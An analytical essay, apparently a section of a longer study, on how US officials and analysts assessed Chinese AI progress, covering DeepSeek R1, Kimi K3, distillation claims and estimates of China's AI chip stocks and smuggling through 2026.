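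SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips in total from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, the H100 and a weaker chip for China called the H20. This doesn't contradict the 2,048 chips in the technical report, since a company can have many more chips than it uses for one training run. The House Select Committee on the CCP later obtained records from Nvidia and concluded that the chipmaker's technical support had allowed DeepSeek to improve R1 dramatically. If so, American help contributed to some of the efficiency that had looked purely Chinese.

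Many people took R1 as proof that export controls had failed. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI policy center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, disputed this kind of inference when he testified on DeepSeek to the House science committee in April 2025. According to CyberScoop, he asked where China's industry might be if American policy had been different. We can't tell from a good Chinese model alone, because it might have been even better with unrestricted chips.

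### Who was wrong, and about what

Devlin and Jervis distinguished between failing to foresee an event, failing to notice signs of it, and using the available information poorly. Investors and senior officials failed to foresee R1 and missed or ignored public signs of it. Outsiders cannot tell whether intelligence analysts used their information poorly, because their estimates are classified. An agency may have warned officials who then paid no attention.

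Amy Zegart, a Stanford intelligence scholar, said on a Hoover Institution podcast (2025) that DeepSeek had surprised the CIA but not Stanford's computer scientists, who had followed it for a couple of years. She did not say how she knew the CIA was surprised, and the computer scientists gave her their account a few weeks after the event, when it was easy to claim foresight. Langan Riekhof and Lin also think that most AI researchers weren't surprised, and they blame the shock on a lack of regular contact between officials and researchers. Jervis doubted that more contact with academics would have helped much on Iran, but the case for such contact looks considerably stronger with DeepSeek.

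"Surprise" also covers several beliefs, some of which were much more wrong than others. The belief about the size of the lag holds up best. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. That gap of a little over four months is within the lead that OpenAI reportedly claimed. The gap is only 46 days if measured from the release of the full version of o1, which R1 matched, but OpenAI must have had o1 in its laboratory for some time before releasing it. None of these dates is compatible with a lead of 18 months.

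The belief about compute was more mistaken. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that outside observers assumed better hardware was always the answer, and so did not consider what Chinese engineers might do with worse chips. V3 showed that a given level of performance took less compute than most people thought. Compute still matters, though, because a company with more chips can use the same methods and get better results.

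People disagree most about whether R1 disproved the belief that Chinese laboratories could only imitate. The Cipher Brief took it as proof that they were "more than capable of innovating". Zegart thought DeepSeek had invented little, but was struck that it had reproduced OpenAI's best performance without seeing how OpenAI did it. Her research assistant traced 201 of the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, and more than half had never trained outside China. Working out an undisclosed method and then publishing it seems much more than imitation, even if someone else reached the result first. The belief that Chinese laboratories could only imitate seems to have rested mainly on plausibility, like the belief about Saddam's weapons.

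The resemblance to Iraq is limited, however, because American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it themselves within days of its release. An error about a released model should therefore not last long. Unreleased models, training methods and chip holdings are much more like traditional intelligence problems.

### Kimi K3 and the size of the gap

By 2026 the US government was testing Chinese models regularly. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months.

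CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success rises with θ − δ. CAISI estimates both from the results, then looks for the date when American models had the same ability as the Chinese model. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

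Most of the gap between the eight-month and two-month estimates comes from the choice of tests. V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one public test of competition mathematics, but 44% to 78% on a private test of software engineering. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because it chose its tests before seeing the results, while developers naturally publish the tests on which their models do well. But CAISI's estimate also depends on its decision to give five fields equal weight. Two of those fields, hacking and abstract reasoning, each relied on a single test on which V4 did poorly.

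On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The next day, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. According to Axios, American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

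A week later, the British and American testing institutes published a narrower study, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), which found K3 well below the best American models at hacking. K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit browser software, while the leading models succeeded in about 20. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes tested only hacking and called the results preliminary, so their study did not establish a general lag, just as the coding test had not shown that the lag was gone.

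Longer records suggest that DeepSeek and K3 changed the gap between American and Chinese models less than the headlines implied. The research group Epoch AI put China's average lag since 2023 at seven months, a finding that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy group SCSP, charts Epoch's combined index and shows the gap shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 appeared, then growing to 9 by November 2025. A later comparison put K3 five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5. By late November 2026 opinion had shifted again, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the prospect of a nine-month lag.

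After 2025, few informed people doubted that China could build competitive models. But the reaction to K3 suggests that many policymakers had simply replaced "China can't" with "China is six months behind", and took too much comfort in that lag. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP reported that Chinese models were no longer "safely" six months behind in areas such as hacking. Their example was a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had judged it comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The five-month lag was almost exactly what people had assumed, but they were wrong to think it made anyone safe.

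### Copying or progress?

The same House report finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, cited an American official who said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

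Chinese developers almost certainly distill American models. In one case in the Reuters report, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model. Anthropic alleges distillation on a much larger scale. According to its figures, which SCSP collected, operators linked to Alibaba had over 28 million exchanges with its Claude models, MiniMax had 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. No outsider has verified these counts and, more importantly, the number of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the firms learned from them. SCSP concludes that benchmark results cannot separate Chinese progress from gains due to distillation.

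Chinese firms copied the outputs of American models, which could explain how they closed the gap but doesn't prove it. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq's aluminum tubes when they treated the tubes' possible use in centrifuges as proof of their purpose.

Distillation also risks becoming an explanation that fits any result. A Chinese model's good results can be attributed to copying, but The Decoder also took K3's poor results at hacking as support for the allegations, presumably because a copied model would be strong only in what it had copied. That may be right, but a laboratory working independently might also neglect hacking or lack the chips to train for it, so K3's poor results are weak evidence of copying.

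There is evidence on both sides of the question of whether DeepSeek built R1 by distilling OpenAI's models. The House committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, according to HSToday. In the Nature paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages they used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could not easily have copied o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI hid it from users. Other researchers soon reproduced the basic effect of R1-Zero's training on small models. The method clearly works without a teacher model, though this doesn't show how much V3 had already learned from one.

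Experiments would provide better evidence. Researchers could train two copies of an open-weight model, one with distilled examples and one without, and measure the difference. American companies could compare the dates and subjects of suspicious queries with the abilities that later appeared in Chinese models. A Chinese model that beats every American model at some task is also informative, because copying alone does not readily explain it. Cutting off access to American models would in principle be the best test, since progress that depended on copying should then slow. But Washington is tightening chip controls at the same time as it cracks down on distillation, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to know which measure caused it.

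### Proposals for better assessment

In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. As of June 2026 the department had published only three, weeks or months late. The K3 assessment took seven days, a large improvement, but covered only hacking. The Zhipu case supports another of Remler's recommendations, that the government ask what Chinese models can do in absolute terms. He argues that a ranking encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

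Tests of released models would not have given officials much warning of R1. To provide that warning, analysts need to know what laboratories are about to do. The Cipher Brief recommends regular assessments of foreign technology by the National Intelligence Council and looser rules on contact with American companies, which analysts may now approach only after a burdensome bureaucratic process. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest giving scientists a rival's constraints and asking what they would build. In 2023, such a team might have worked out what could be done with H800s. Langan Riekhof and Lin also propose a standing devil's advocate for policymakers, which seems less promising, judging by the Israeli team that argued Saddam had disarmed.

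But evaluators who race to test every new model within 72 hours could end up like the CIA's analysts on Iran, who were too busy with daily items to take up the larger question. Remler's other proposal, a report on China's AI industry every six months, would leave more time for such questions. The reports would be even more useful if each one included dated predictions, as Gwern's essay did, and the next began by checking them.

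## Chinese computing power, 2022–2026: estimating chip stocks and smuggling

Chip holdings are much harder to assess than released models. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could openly buy the A100, a leading Nvidia AI chip, and outsiders could use public companies' accounts to estimate how many they had bought. The United States then restricted the A100 and its successor, the H100. Nvidia sold China versions of both chips, the A800 and H800, until Washington restricted those too in October 2023. From April 2025, Nvidia also needed a license to sell the H20, a much weaker chip it had designed to comply with the 2023 rules. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the H20.

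Each round of export controls gave Chinese buyers more reason to use smugglers, shell companies and data centers abroad. This made it harder to estimate how much computing power they had, and therefore whether the controls were working.

In the spring of 2026, Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to estimate China's total computing power in the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?* He measured it in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic as a multiple of the H100's. He estimated that China had legally imported 460,000 H100-equivalents, made 904,000 and smuggled in 452,000, and that its companies could use another 1.03 million in other countries. The total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. He was most confident about the legal imports and least confident about the chips abroad.

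Counting chips in H100-equivalents can understate how useful the H20 is for running trained models. Each H20 counts as only 15% of an H100, so the 1.5 million that China bought add up to 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

### From known sellers to a national total

Most smuggling estimates go back to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Their median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000. They multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Newspapers had found some evidence on both. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70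 distributors and spoke to 25. The New York Times found nearly 100 and spoke to 11, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000 chips.

When Epoch AI later adapted this calculation, it used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, give a total of roughly 118,000 chips. The low ends give fewer than 8,000 and the high ends give 1.8 million. Sellers looking for customers may also exaggerate what they can deliver.

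The first argument in the CNAS paper is that historical precedent should lead us to expect smuggling. This is reasonable, but it rests on plausibility in Jervis's sense. It supports the belief that smuggling happens but doesn't show how much there is.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates the total in two ways. On the export side, Epoch listed public allegations of chips leaving the legal supply chain. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

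Epoch then had to guess what share of smuggling journalists and authorities detect. Its median assumption is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. Since nobody knows the rate for chips, Epoch relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

This guess matters more than anything else in the export-side calculation. Suppose 130,000 H100-equivalents from the alleged cases reached China. If they are a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 520,000, close to Epoch's export-side median of 530,000. If they are a tenth, the total is 1.3 million, and if they are 80%, it is about 160,000.

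On the Chinese side, Epoch extended the count of sellers through 2025 and got a median of 700,000. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch considers it "almost certain" that the true figure is above 300,000. That seems slightly overconfident, since the export-side range goes down to 180,000 and prosecutors have yet to prove most of the allegations.

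The headline figures from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch look further apart than they are, because they cover different years and use different units. Epoch put the medians on the same footing:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
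| Through 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

For 2024, Epoch's count of chips is only about a quarter higher than CNAS's. Most of Epoch's total comes from 2025, when smugglers began supplying Blackwells, Nvidia's next generation of chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk also treated CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although CNAS had assumed that about a third were older A100s. With Epoch's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

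These studies confirm one another less than their similar results suggest. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, Epoch used CNAS's method for the Chinese market, and all of them relied on much the same press reports. The foreign intelligence services that agreed about Iraq had also relied on shared sources.

### How much the smuggled share could vary

Epoch's comparisons imply that China's legal imports and domestic production together came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The smuggled share of the chips inside China is then:

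smuggled / (smuggled + 1.2 million)

Under Epoch's low, middle and high estimates, smuggled chips provide 19%, 35% and 57% of China's compute, so smuggling could be anything from a useful supplement to the main source. Adding ChinaTalk's median estimate for chips abroad to the total lowers the middle share to 23%.

Even the high figure would leave China far behind. Epoch AI has judged smuggling unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the largest American cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped enough of Google's own chips to equal 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

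### Two sets of customs records

Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on sellers' stories. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

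We would expect a discrepancy like this if exporters lied to Malaysian customs and importers told Chinese customs the truth. The importers have less to hide, since China does not forbid the sale of chips that America restricts. Malaysian officers have caught exporters lying. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes 72 servers declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a similar case from October.

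Trade records also differ for innocent reasons, for example when countries classify the same goods differently. And the $3.2 billion difference is the value of servers, not a count of restricted chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, it would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. That fits easily within Epoch's total, but adding the two could count many of the same servers twice.

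A rise in Malaysia's imports is much less informative. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reported that Malaysia had imported $6.45 billion of graphics chips in four months, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, and that this had raised fears of rerouting to China. But Malaysia was also building data centers very quickly. Its imports would have risen with or without rerouting, so the rise is weak evidence of smuggling, just as Iraq's secrecy about its aluminum tubes was weak evidence of a nuclear program.

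Counting only documented shipments gives a much lower figure. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total, or less than half of 1% of the Malaysian discrepancy. C4ADS warned that its findings almost certainly understated the problem, but a reader who saw only the dollar figure might think smuggling trivial. The Federal Reserve (2026) addressed a similar problem by labeling its data on Chinese AI systems as lower bounds. Without such a label, a low count could discourage the intelligence collection needed to correct it, as the belief that Iran was stable once did.

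### Huawei's output

American officials and outside researchers have given very different figures for Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year, but warned against taking false comfort from this. Zakaria, using Epoch's data, later estimated that China had acquired about 1.25 million Ascend chips since the start of 2024, equivalent to 700,000 H100s.

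If both figures were right, Huawei would have had to make most of those chips outside 2025, which is hard to believe. The figures may differ partly because of what counts as making a chip. Huawei had obtained a large stock of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, from a Taiwanese manufacturer through intermediaries. It could package these into more finished chips than Chinese factories could have produced from scratch. But an official who relied on the 200,000 figure would still have underestimated how many chips Chinese laboratories were about to receive.

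Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. These comparisons suggest that the controls on chipmaking tools and memory matter a great deal. But they do not show how much China can do with the chips it has, because Huawei's output can grow even as it falls further behind Nvidia.

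### Chips that never enter China

Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad without breaking American rules until November 2026. Fortune (2025) summarized a case in which Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. Their company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to Tom's Hardware. When Singapore became stricter, the Malaysian data center asked the company to register in Malaysia.

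Zakaria doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large training runs, because communicating over long distances causes delays. The Malaysian case suggests that they can, since engineers who bring their data with them hardly need a fast connection to China.

His estimate of about 1 million chips abroad is mostly guesswork. He asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. Teoh (2026) notes in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia does not require data centers to disclose their end users. People in the industry think about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that half could run about 500,000 of them. But some of the capacity must be for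 ordinary computing, and newer chips do more work per watt.

On 15 November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to close this route (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licenses for most exports of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

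The rule could make rented compute easier or harder to measure. License applications would give American officials information they have lacked. But Chinese customers who used to sign ordinary leases now have a reason to hide their identities by renting through local companies, as chip buyers did after 2022.

### Working backward from demand

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated China's chips from the work they do. He thinks chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. He assumes installed chips are busy 55% of the time, so this work requires about 431,000. He adds 128,000 for training. To get that figure, he raised the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 by half, because he believes Chinese laboratories understate their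 use, and then scaled up the result.

This gives a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino then divides by the share of China's chips that are working at a given moment. A share of 20% gives a total of 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's, while 10% gives 5.6 million and 30% gives 1.9 million. He chose 20% based on conversations and the range others had proposed.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or unused between training runs. If only 20% of China's chips are working at a given moment, Corvino should divide the number working (about 270,000 on his own figures) by 0.2, which would give a total of roughly 1.4 million.

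The match between the two totals is weak evidence, because one loosely supported assumption can double the result. The two men did not compare notes until they had finished, and ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that it might be on the right track. Corvino himself acknowledged that both might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

One of Zakaria's readers pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it would be equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. It would be equivalent to only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

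Corvino also projected that China's total would reach 5 million by the end of 2026 if the demand for running models doubled, 11 million if it grew fivefold and 22 million if it grew tenfold. The two higher figures now look very unlikely. In October, Epoch AI found that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China. At that share, 11 million in China would imply 110 million worldwide, more than five times the world stock when Corvino wrote. Rented chips could account for only part of the difference. Demand may still have grown fivefold if Chinese companies made fuller use of the chips they already had.

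### Missing chips and interested parties

American analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons. Concealment was a minor problem in Iran, where the protests took place in the open. Chip smuggling is more like Iraq, except that prosecutors and customs officers have independent evidence of concealment. Estimators are therefore right to assume that they miss some smuggling, but they can explain any shortage of cases by assuming a low enough detection rate. Epoch at least states its assumption, so a reader who disagrees can substitute another number.

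Analysts can also easily mistake missing chips for smuggled ones. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia did not see, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. The 2002 estimate was less careful when it used Iraq's old stockpile to set an upper limit on what the country still had.

In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job for eleven days over an affair with Megaspeed's former head, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion a smear. The scandal made smuggling by Megaspeed seem more plausible, but *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) noted that nobody outside knew how many chips had reached China or how. The Commerce Department then put the company on a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed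 and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

Many of the sources have a stake in the answer. Nvidia, which loses sales when controls tighten, has said that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". It does limit its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49% and ask them for information about their customers, but its flat denial is hard to reconcile with the seizures and the Supermicro indictment. CNAS and C4ADS want stricter enforcement, which a high estimate helps to justify, though both acknowledge how little they can observe. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country, at a time when data centers made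 up 44% of newly approved investment there.

Opponents of controls can argue from heavy smuggling that controls are futile, or from light smuggling that they need no tightening. Their better evidence is about Chinese industry. Huang said in May 2025 that the controls had failed and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%. Chinese chipmakers have clearly gained customers, but black-market buyers have reportedly paid several times the original price for Nvidia chips, so Chinese production was evidently not meeting demand.

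### What could move the estimates

New prosecutions usually raise estimates. The Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. But a new case can mean either that there was more smuggling than people thought or that investigators are catching more of it. If investigators searched much harder and found few new cases from 2024 and 2025, Epoch should raise its assumed detection rate and lower its total. If a full audit of Megaspeed found the missing chips outside China, Epoch would have to remove about 40% of the H100-equivalents on its list of allegations.

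Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, so the discrepancy with China's records should shrink in 2026 if the permits work. If a similar discrepancy appears with Thailand or Vietnam, the smugglers have probably changed routes. Analysts can use a known data center's power consumption to estimate the maximum number of chips it could be running, whether it is in Inner Mongolia or Malaysia, but not to determine who owns or rents them. Cloud companies could supply that information if Washington required them to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024.

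Researchers have also begun to look for evidence in the AI models. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they found "fingerprints" of the restricted chips. If the method is reliable, it shows that Chinese developers have used Blackwells, but not how many or where. Chips rented in Malaysia would presumably leave the same traces as chips bought from a smuggler.
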